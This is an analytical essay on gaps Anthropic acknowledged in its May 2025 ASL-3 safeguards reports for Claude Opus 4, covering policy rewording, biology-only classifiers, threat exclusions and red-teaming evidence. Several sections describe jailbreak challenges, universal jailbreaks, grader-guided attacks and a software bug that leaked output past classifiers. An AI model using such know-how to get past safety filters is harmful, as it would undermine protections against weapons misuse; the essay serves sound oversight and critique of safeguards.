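# Gaps Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 ASL-3 safeguards report

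## What Anthropic published in May 2025 and what it had promised

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI language models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model released under the policy's third level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). With the model it published an announcement and two reports, in which it argued that it had met the ASL-3 Standard. It also conceded that some controls were at an early stage, that it had set some threats aside, and that it had done much of its testing on an earlier system than the one it was releasing.

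How serious those concessions are depends on what Anthropic had promised, and the promises changed between 2023 and 2025.

### How the policy works

In the RSP, Anthropic names in advance an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, called a Capability Threshold, and promises not to train or release a model with that ability until certain protections are ready. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a chess-playing bot as its example of ASL-1. ASL-2, the baseline for every Claude model before Opus 4, includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves.

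The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force at the release, a model crosses CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines significant help by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge to start with. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

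A model that crosses CBRN-3 needs protection against both misuse and theft. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one. Someone who types questions into Claude has to get past Anthropic's safeguards, which include refusal training, filters and monitoring. Someone who has copied the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on other machines without the filters or monitoring. Even the refusal training would then offer little protection, since Anthropic expected that a thief could almost certainly remove it by further training, for less than 1% of what the original training cost. Perfect security around the weights also achieves little if a prompt posted on a public forum will get any paying customer past the filters.

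### What the ASL-3 Standard requires

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard deals with misuse. Its overall goal is that Anthropic's measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and Anthropic has to satisfy seven criteria to show this:

1. Threat modelling: a compelling case that Anthropic has mapped the ways an attacker could do catastrophic harm with the released system.
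2. Defence in depth: several layers of protection, each meant to catch what slips through the one before.
3. Red-teaming, meaning tests by people who play the attacker: a demonstration that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help with any consistency.
4. Rapid remediation: proof that Anthropic will find and repair breaches before they add meaningfully to an attacker's power.
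5. Monitoring: evidence, specified beforehand, that would show the system is running within the accepted risk, and a regular review.
6. Trusted users: rules for giving vetted customers a less restricted model, with other controls to make up the difference.
7. Third-party environments: documents showing how all this holds when a partner company hosts the model.

The goal of the ASL-3 Security Standard is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard has four criteria. Two of them, threat modelling and third-party environments, parallel criteria on the misuse side, and a third requires a plan for audits. The fourth, by far the broadest, requires Anthropic to follow established security frameworks, including access controls, software supply chain security, monitoring, and having roughly 5–10% of staff work on security or closely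 related tasks. "Most attackers" includes criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and, within limits, Anthropic's own employees, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

### From a list of measures to a goal

Version 1.0 of the RSP, published in 2023, had no such criteria. It listed specific actions Anthropic would take, many of them under the words "we commit". Anthropic would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days. Each release would have to withstand attacks by world-class experts, probably for many dozens of hours in each subject area. Staff would access the weights through managed interfaces rather than by downloading them.

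In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this list with the two goals and eleven criteria. The 30 days of log retention became "any necessary retention of logs", given as an example of what might satisfy a criterion. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic says it is not trying to set a number of hours. Anthropic disclosed the change in the 2024 policy's changelog, which describes the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Its stated reason was that it wanted room to adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks and the available defences.

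That is a respectable reason, because a list written in 2023 could easily have tied engineers to measures that turned out to be useless and left out better ones. The filters at the centre of the 2025 safeguards, for example, rest on research that Anthropic published only in 2025. But replacing a list with a goal also makes failure harder to see. Outsiders could have checked a list for missing items, but now they have to judge whether Anthropic's measures are enough to meet the goal, usually without the internal evidence. Under the policy, Anthropic's own executives make the final judgement.

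Critics saw the same thing happening in the tests that decide when stronger safeguards are due. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the trigger no longer depended on tests specified beforehand, but on the judgement of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. The same commenter thought the 2023 version was already weak, because it let Anthropic decide after the fact that a test had been overly conservative. So the earlier trigger was less fixed than a comparison of the two versions can suggest.

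On the day it announced version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic also published a description of the ASL-3 safeguards it planned to build. The description, which Anthropic called "non-binding", set out four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen groups of security controls. The May 2025 reports can be compared with this description and with the three versions of the policy.

| Text | Date | What it contains on ASL-3 | Standing on 22 May 2025 |
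|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Specific measures against misuse and theft | Replaced in October 2024 |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Two goals, with seven and four criteria | Replaced by later versions that kept the criteria |
| October 2024 plan | 15 October 2024 | Four layers against misuse, seventeen groups of security controls | Never binding |
| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The same criteria, with a narrower duty concerning insiders | In force |

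Only RSP 2.2 bound Anthropic when Opus 4 came out, but in a limited sense, because the policy is neither a law nor a contract. Anthropic wrote it, interprets it, and can amend it with the approval of its Board of Directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's safety reports. The policy still required Anthropic to restrict both the release of the model and the training of more capable ones if it could not show that it met the ASL-3 criteria.

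Anthropic broke no promise by leaving out something that was in the October 2024 plan. The plan is still useful evidence because it records what Anthropic's own teams thought good ASL-3 protection would look like seven months before they had to deliver it, when they had no finished product to defend.

### The documents of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the activation report, is the broader of the two reports and covers misuse and security in 25 pages. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the longer argument on misuse. A short web announcement summarises the case for the public, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which runs to more than 120 pages, gives the results of tests on the model itself.

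Anthropic published less detail about security than about deployment. RSP 2.2 calls for a Safeguards Report on each required standard, and Anthropic published a redacted one for deployment. Its public account of security is a chapter of the activation report, which describes many of the measures only "at a high level", to save space and because security professionals already know them.

The title pages of both reports name Anthropic but no individual authors. Under RSP 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. They then share the decision and the underlying report with the Board and the Trust before the release. Kaplan had become Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Anthropic's system card describes a similar process for choosing the level for Opus 4, in which one internal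 team tested the model, another criticised the first team's findings, and the same two officers made the final decision. Neither decision required an outsider's agreement. The 2024 policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and does not judge whether the safeguards work.

The public version of the Deployment Safeguards Report leaves out company secrets, information that might help attackers, and what Anthropic called preliminary analyses. Some of these omissions are sensible, since a detailed account of the feared weapons would help people who want to build them. The omissions mostly affect two of the seven criteria, threat modelling and third-party environments. Anthropic published a summary of its threat modelling and kept the details internal. For third-party environments, it stated that the documentation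 exists but that it would not share it, for confidentiality reasons. Readers outside the company therefore have to take most of the threat modelling, and everything about third-party environments, on trust.

Anthropic claimed to have met the standard, but it also made some general admissions. It wrote in the activation report that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect", and near the end that it was "not declaring that we have achieved total assurance" against the threats it had in mind. Such admissions are easy for a company to make and would be true of any security system. The admissions about named controls and tests are much more informative.

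The most consequential passage in either report may be Anthropic's explanation of how it read its own rule. It acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret "robust to persistent attempts" in more than one way. It took the phrase to mean that it must identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals to acquire and use these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It rejected any reading that would oblige it to guard against every path, however unlikely, or to stop every attempt. Its two main reasons were that the criteria on repair and monitoring only make sense if some attacks will get through, and that the RSP describes itself as proportional and iterative. It added that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field),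 and that the standard was meant to end that.

The second half of the rejection is easy to accept, because it would be unreasonable to demand safeguards that never fail. The first half is more debatable, because "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths is a milder test than the red-teaming criterion, which requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently from any generally accessible system.

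### A precautionary activation

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without stating that the model was dangerous enough to need it. In the system card, it called the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". The company had begun preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tasks, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan told *TIME* that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic did not conclude from this evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It had ruled out only the need for the next level up, ASL-4.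 In the announcement, Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold.

Under RSP 2.2, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic described this rule as a requirement in the background section of the same announcement, and it wrote in the system card that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4. On the ordinary meaning of those passages, the ASL-3 standard applied in full from the day of release and would continue to apply until tests cleared the model. This weakens the defence that a gap in the protections was not automatically a breach of the policy because the policy might not have required them. The uncertainty about Opus 4 does affect how much damage a gap was likely to do, since the model may have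 been less dangerous than the standard assumes.

Because the October 2024 change turned the rule into a goal, a gap in one control is a breach only if the remaining controls fail to make up for it.

Anthropic's online log of policy updates, which has entries up to August 2026, contains no finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The difficulty of settling such questions evidently extended beyond that model. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it wrote of a "zone of ambiguity", according to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, and accepted that some of the assumptions behind its original scheme had not fully worked out.

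### Four kinds of gap

The admissions in the two reports are of different kinds, and a fair reading treats each kind differently.

An unfinished control is a safeguard that Anthropic had put in place but described as incomplete. For example, Anthropic called its limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights "preliminary" and expected to tighten them over time. How much an unfinished control matters depends mostly on how well the other defences compensated for it in the meantime and whether Anthropic later finished it.

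An excluded threat is an attacker or a method that Anthropic placed outside the standard. A foreign intelligence service that designed an attack specifically for Anthropic could steal the weights without the company breaking any promise. The theft would be just as harmful, so it matters whether Anthropic had good reasons for the exclusion.

Weak evidence for a safeguard is a different problem, because the safeguard may still work well. The human red-teaming that Anthropic reported in most detail tested earlier filters trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The filters it released with Opus 4 were smaller and initially focused only on biological weapons. Good results on the earlier filters give some confidence in the later ones, but less than a direct test would.

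A reworded promise is a commitment whose text Anthropic changed before it was due. Comparing the reports only with RSP 2.2 will miss these promises, because the original wording appears only in older versions and nothing in the current text is unmet. An admission can belong to two kinds at once. Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the Security Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, roughly those employees who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. Theft by such an employee is therefore both an excluded threat and an example of a reworded promise.

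## The classifiers covered only biological weapons

Anthropic's main new defence against misuse in May 2025 was a set of real-time classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard, as Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but at release the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

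### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the document it builds them from. According to the activation report, staff wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of Anthropic's models into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but also bear on the threats the company fears. They used it to generate artificial prompts and answers in every category, then trained language models on these examples to block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones through.

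The borderline category is the hardest to get right. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A filter that blocked every question about growing viruses would stop these scientists too.

A classifier of this kind learns to recognize the subjects covered by its constitution. If the constitution has no rules about nerve agents, the training data contains no nerve-agent questions to block, and the classifier will catch such questions only when they happen to resemble its biology examples. The older protections, mainly Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests, have to handle the rest.

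Anthropic had reasons to cover few subjects. Filters that cover more subjects are likely to block more harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic also argued in the Deployment Safeguards Report that narrow filters give people less incentive to look for jailbreaks, because the filters affect few applications and customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

### Where Anthropic disclosed the limit

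In a footnote to the activation report, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was evaluating whether to extend them to "some other CBRN threats", but it gave no reason or date.

The main text of the web announcement suggests broader coverage. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the classifiers on "harmful and harmless CBRN-related prompts and completions" and that they would block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". The announcement apparently also had a footnote explaining that Anthropic was starting with biological weapons because it believed that they "account for the vast majority of the risk". This wording comes from a copy of the page that a third-party site made in April 2026. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic disclosed the limit in both the report and the announcement, each time in a footnote.

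The Deployment Safeguards Report, which makes the main case that Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard, never says outright that the classifiers covered only biological weapons. A careful reader can infer this from the pre-release tests, which ask about biology. The omission affects the report's conclusion, where Anthropic claims that attackers will now find it significantly harder to develop or obtain universal jailbreaks that draw out "CBRN-relevant information". Anthropic had evidence for this claim in biology, but its published defence for chemical weapons was mostly refusal training, and it says in the same report that many publicly known universal jailbreaks get around refusals in most current models. Unless an unpublished defence filled the gap, someone seeking help with a nerve agent faced roughly the same obstacles as under the previous level, ASL-2.

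Technical difficulty does not explain the choice. The earlier filters had targeted chemical weapons, so Anthropic knew that the method could work for chemistry.

### What the policy asked for

Version 1.0 of the RSP was more explicit about subjects. In it, Anthropic promised expert red-teaming that would cover, "at a minimum", cybersecurity and the causes of extreme CBRN risks. It also called for classifiers or similar technology to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, but did not specify which subjects they had to cover.

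In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic already treated some of the four kinds of weapon as more urgent than others. It named bioweapons as its first area of evaluation work and noted that some CBRN domains would become more or less relevant over time. Readers of that policy could have expected biology to come first, but it was surprising that Anthropic activated the whole standard with filters for biology only.

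From October 2024, the policy required robustness against misuse of "the capability in question". For Opus 4, that capability was the CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The requirement no longer covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic confirmed in the announcement that its ASL-3 measures did not aim to address anything unrelated to CBRN. Anthropic's October 2024 plan also referred to CBRN technologies in general.

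Neither safeguards report shows that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for chemical or nuclear weapons, and the burden of proof lay with Anthropic. The company could have defended the narrower scope by arguing that the capability in question was biological, and that the model gave novices no significant help with those other weapons. Its published examples of what Opus 4 did better than its predecessor fit that argument, since they include tasks on acquiring viruses.

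### Threats outside the model

Even within biology, Anthropic designed its safeguards around a particular kind of attack. It expected people without expert training to need weeks or months, and dozens of queries, to develop a weapon with a model's help. After consulting the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drawing on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it concluded that such projects demand much knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have one or more bottleneck steps. Such an attacker would have to return to the model repeatedly, so safeguards that made reliable access difficult would remove most of the danger even if they occasionally failed.

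This picture makes some exclusions easy to defend. In the activation report, Anthropic said that its measures were not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anyone can look the formula up, and knowing it barely helps an attacker. The classifiers did not target sarin anyway, because it is a chemical weapon.

The announcement also excludes non-universal jailbreaks, which work on some dangerous questions but not on most. Somebody who needs dozens of good answers will get little from a jailbreak that works once. But the case for this exclusion is weaker if projects have a step where most attempts fail, because one complete answer about that step could help more than many answers about the easy ones.

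In the Deployment Safeguards Report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had less protection against approaches to CBRN weapons other than those it had focused on. It thought these other approaches were less likely but said it was uncertain about this. Because Anthropic kept the approaches it focused on secret, outsiders cannot tell how much is less protected.

The most questionable exclusion is that of brief help from the model. Anthropic "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis any threat that did not involve weeks or months of contact with the model. It acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out alone, and that it had no confident view of how likely this was. It argued that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. The classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, but Anthropic said it was harder to be sure of the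 benefit in such cases.

Anthropic's own experiments make the exclusion look less justified. To measure how much Claude could help with a biological weapon, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists the results for Opus 4. Participants using a version without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. Scores were therefore about two and a half times as high after two days with the model, which is not far from the scenario Anthropic had set aside. Every participant made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written, and two days is much longer than a single conversation. But since Anthropic itself uses a two-day exercise to measure danger, it has a weak basis for leaving anything shorter than weeks out of its main analysis.

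### Anthropic's reading of the standard

Anthropic justified these limits by reading "robust to persistent attempts" as a requirement to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Besides its arguments from the repair and monitoring criteria, it defended this qualitative test on the practical ground that nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. Without them, it could not name a level of risk and show that its safeguards kept the risk below it. It also warned that a stricter reading could require measures too burdensome for their benefits, which might draw effort away from other work on reducing risk.

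The report rejected two stricter readings, a duty to block every path and a duty to stop every attempt, and both are extreme. But it did not discuss a more moderate reading, under which Anthropic should put serious obstacles in front of each of the four kinds of weapon while accepting that some attacks will succeed. The biology-only classifiers are hardest to defend on that reading.

The policy's wording supports some of the exclusions much better than others. The red-teaming criterion is about attackers who can "consistently elicit" information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. "Consistently" fits the focus on universal jailbreaks, and a formula that anyone can look up does not greatly increase an attacker's ability to cause such harm.

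The policy's text gives less support for excluding short bursts. It uses "persistent" to describe how hard the attacker tries, whereas Anthropic's threat model requires the guidance to be persistent. Someone who spends three weeks getting past the filters and then obtains one long, detailed plan has made a persistent attempt in any ordinary sense. The threat-modelling criterion requires a compelling case that the threats have been "sufficiently mapped out". "Sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, but the criterion requires more than a list of the few most likely threats.

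The standard's wording does not single out biology. The best support in the text for covering only biological weapons is the word "catastrophic", which Anthropic illustrated in 2023 with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If novices could not cause harm on that scale with chemical weapons, even with Claude's help, those weapons would fall outside the standard.

Anthropic made roughly this case in its February 2026 Risk Report, nine months after the release. A pathogen can cause a pandemic, and Anthropic argued that a lack of knowledge and skill is a large part of what stops people from making such a pathogen, so AI could make a real difference. Causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. With radiological and nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting the materials. The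 blogger thezvi disputes much else in Anthropic's later risk assessments, but agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that pandemic agents should be the focus and calls a chemical attack terrible but a much smaller threat.

This is a good argument for putting biology first, but it rests largely on the size of the harm, whereas Anthropic's reading of the standard selects paths by likelihood. In a post defending its attention to biological risk, Anthropic placed biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". A consistent reading would rank paths by both likelihood and severity. Biology would probably still come first, but chemical weapons might also rank high enough to need their own filter, even if they are less dangerous than a pandemic.

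### How much of biology the classifiers blocked

Before the release, Anthropic checked the classifiers' coverage on several sets of biology questions and published figures for three. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or an answer from the model.

| Test | What it contains | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Public questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
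| VCT (Virology Capabilities Test) | Difficult virology questions, with images | 72.3% |
| Internal biology trial | Material from Anthropic's own study of planning an attack | 100% |

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block every question in the tests behind the first two figures. The tests' designers had left out the most dangerous material to avoid spreading it. WMDP uses proxy questions, and VCT omits some clearly hazardous information. A working virologist might reasonably ask many of the remaining questions. The figures therefore do not mean that the classifiers missed a third of dangerous requests.

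For the same reason, the two figures are weak evidence that the classifiers worked well. Among the questions that got through, Anthropic did not separate those it meant to allow from those the classifiers missed. It also gave no separate results for WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity sections.

The perfect score is more relevant, since the internal trial involved planning the kind of attack Anthropic feared. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts the test contained, and it had designed the trial, the threat model and the constitution itself. The score suggests that the classifiers fit Anthropic's idea of an attack, but it cannot reveal a route that Anthropic left out.

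### Changes in scope after May 2025

As of late 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it had extended its blocking classifiers to chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its later documents are ambiguous. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced a more efficient version in January 2026, again opens with CBRN weapons as a whole. In February, when Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0, it described the ASL-3 deployment standard as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons".

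The February Risk Report has the most detail. In it, Anthropic changed the label for its threat model from "CBRN" to "CB", for chemical and biological. It said its refusal lines were "quite broad" on the relevant topics, and that it paid outside firms to search for jailbreaks relevant to both kinds of weapon. Yet the hackers in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, were trying to get answers to eight biological questions. Anthropic also listed the significant changes to its safeguards since May 2025. It had repeatedly altered the classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run, but it did not mention extending them to a new subject. It redacted one item on the list and one section on safeguards, so it may have extended them without announcing it.

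Anthropic said it was working closely with the US Department of Energy to model the risks of nuclear weapons. It did not say whether this work had changed what the classifiers block. Anthropic narrowed its description of the threat from radiological and nuclear weapons, and there is no clear sign that it expanded the classifiers to cover them.

Within biology the filters became much broader. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than Opus 4, classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and the system passed them to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. The system still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design that could be used for good or harm. Some questions about chemical weapons may well trigger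 the toxicology rules, though Anthropic presents the whole system as a biology safeguard. Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet use Fable 5 for their work, which lends some support to its original preference for a narrow filter.

Cybersecurity is the clearest addition outside biology. RSP 1.0 had included it, but the ASL-3 standard left it out. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where extra safeguards restrict the model.

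Anthropic also discovered that the biology classifiers, the central safeguard in its ASL-3 case, had not been running everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they were switched off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even low-resource attackers. When Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

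Evidence about the chemical risk remained thin. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic was testing whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to create a novel weapon, a higher threshold than the one for Opus 4. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

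## The deployed classifiers had not been through the main red-teaming

Before the release, Anthropic had hundreds of people attack its classifiers in a large public test. The Deployment Safeguards Report relies on the results but states that the classifiers tested were "not the classifiers deployed in production". For the released version, Anthropic had automated tests and a round of human attacks that the report describes in a few lines.

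### From "fail to elicit" to "highly unlikely"

In 2023 Anthropic promised a release test with a clear standard for failure. World-class experts, working with prompt engineers, would attack the system as deployed to customers, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on. For the system to pass, they had to "fail to elicit" information that was detailed and accurate enough, and came often enough, to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The experts had to specialise in the threat being tested, so students and people with only general knowledge of the field did not qualify. Anthropic also said it might run controlled experiments comparing people with and without access to the model.

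The October 2024 criterion requires that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The attackers no longer have to be world-class, and the safeguards no longer fail if an attacker occasionally succeeds. The help must also "greatly" increase their ability to do harm compared with other available tools, where the older text used "significantly". Anthropic leaves the pass mark open in the same footnote as the number of hours, because a sensible pass mark depends on how well the company can monitor for jailbreaks and how fast it can respond.

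The new wording is stricter in one respect. Anthropic could have passed the 2023 test if a team of experts gave up after some dozens of hours, even if a more patient attacker might have succeeded in the third week. The 2024 criterion is a claim about what attackers in the world can do, which is harder to support. But it is also much harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic has failed it. Anthropic saw a handful of attacks succeed completely, which would have been very awkward under the 2023 policy but can be compatible with the 2024 one.

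### The public challenge

In its best-documented test, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers that blocked dangerous questions about chemical weapons. Participants received eight such questions and looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all of them. A grader compared each answer with a rubric of details that a model without safeguards tends to give, and participants received the results.

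On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, but only four went on to answer all eight questions. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Their methods did not transfer easily from one question to the next. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, and the last took at least three more hours even after seven successes.

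Anthropic concluded that finding a universal jailbreak takes substantial effort from skilled people. This conclusion is fair. The grader may even have made the classifiers look weaker than they were, because a real attacker without specialist training would have nobody to tell them which answers were good enough.

Still, four out of 339 is little comfort, because one person can pass a jailbreak on to others, who then skip most of the work. How long it takes until somebody in a large crowd succeeds, and what that person then does, matter more. Fifty hours is also short for the attacker Anthropic had in mind, who spends weeks or months on a weapon. Anthropic answered that an attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before any bounty hunter or hobbyist did, because Anthropic could fix any method it heard about. That may be right, but it depends on how well Anthropic detects and fixes jailbreaks,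 which a red-teaming result cannot establish.

Anthropic had better results in an earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about CBRN weapons. They estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, and none got more than six answers with similar detail.

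One participant seemed to have succeeded, until the researchers found that a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. They concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first in that study, and their prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. Refusing so many requests makes a filter hard to get past, but a commercial product cannot refuse as many because paying customers will not tolerate it for long.

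### What changed between the tests and the release

Anthropic itself gave the main reasons to doubt that the deployed classifiers were as robust as those in the public challenge. They were smaller, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms. A smaller model costs less to run on every message but is likely to be worse at recognising a disguised question. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If Anthropic raises the threshold, the classifier blocks fewer innocent users but lets more dangerous exchanges through. Anthropic accepted that there was "no guarantee" the deployed system would be as robust as the results implied.

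The subject had also changed, from chemical to biological weapons. Sharma and colleagues had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so Anthropic conceded that its results might not hold for the questions a real attacker needs answered. It also expected attackers to improve, because few companies protected models with classifiers of this kind at the time and even skilled jailbreakers had little practice against them.

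The released classifiers were not necessarily weak. Better training could have made up for their smaller size, and Anthropic had some evidence that it did.

### Automated tests of the release candidate

For one test, a biology expert wrote 25 questions of the kind Anthropic expected an attacker to ask. Anthropic applied various known jailbreak methods to them and removed any version too complicated for an unrestricted model to answer. The release candidate blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of the resulting 10,000 examples.

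Another test reused attacks that outside bounty hunters had devised against an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic kept only those that drew out at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Its previous system, in which red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours, blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, missing about a quarter as many.

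The argument is that people could not break the old system and the new one does better on the same attacks, so people should find the new one at least as hard to break. This is the best published evidence about the classifiers Anthropic was about to release, but it has several weak points.

The bounty hunters had searched for weaknesses in an early version of the classifiers. A different system would probably do better on the attacks they found even if it were no stronger overall, because nobody had searched as long for its own weaknesses. Anthropic also did not say whether it had excluded these attacks, or similar ones, from the new classifiers' training data.

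The 99.7% score is also compatible with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that beat the classifiers on every question. About 30 examples got through, and there were only 25 questions, so one such method could account for 25 of the failures. If the failures were instead scattered over many methods, an attacker would gain little from any of them. To rule out a universal jailbreak, a reader would need separate results for each method, which Anthropic did not publish.

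Anthropic took the answers in its robustness tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was older and less capable than Opus 4. If it also used a model of that generation to decide which disguises were too complicated, it may have thrown out some that Opus 4 could have followed.

Above all, a fixed set of attacks does not adapt when it is blocked, as a human attacker would. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), Anthropic's later paper on improved classifiers, warned that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can fit their defences to a limited set of cases, and called regular human red-teaming essential.

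### The jailbreaks Anthropic already knew about

Before the launch, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, to let invited researchers try to break the new ASL-3 classifiers, which were then protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's staff and outside partners also tested release candidates. Anthropic counted this work, along with the earlier research, towards the red-teaming criterion.

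Anthropic did not give the number of participants, hours or attempts for any of this testing. It acknowledged that the bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and said it had found effective remedies for all of them. It did not say exactly how many there were, or whether it had applied every remedy before customers got access.

A footnote in the Deployment Safeguards Report explains the phrase "potentially effective." All the universal jailbreaks found by then seemed to make the model's answers worse. A jailbreak might still count as highly effective if the loss was small, and Anthropic wrote that it was often unclear whether the loss was small enough.

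The published evidence gave Anthropic good grounds for saying that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. But the criterion requires more than that, and Anthropic gave no figures for the human tests closest to the released system. Its case therefore depends a good deal on the claim that jailbroken answers are of little use.

### How much worse a jailbreak makes the answers

The public challenge offers some support for that claim. Anthropic compared the average rubric score of the successful jailbreaks with the average for a model without safeguards, and wrote that the unrestricted model's score was "consistently much higher". On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned between 59% and 75% of the unrestricted model's score. On question 2, the jailbroken answers scored higher, averaging 4.8 points compared with 4.4 for the unrestricted model.

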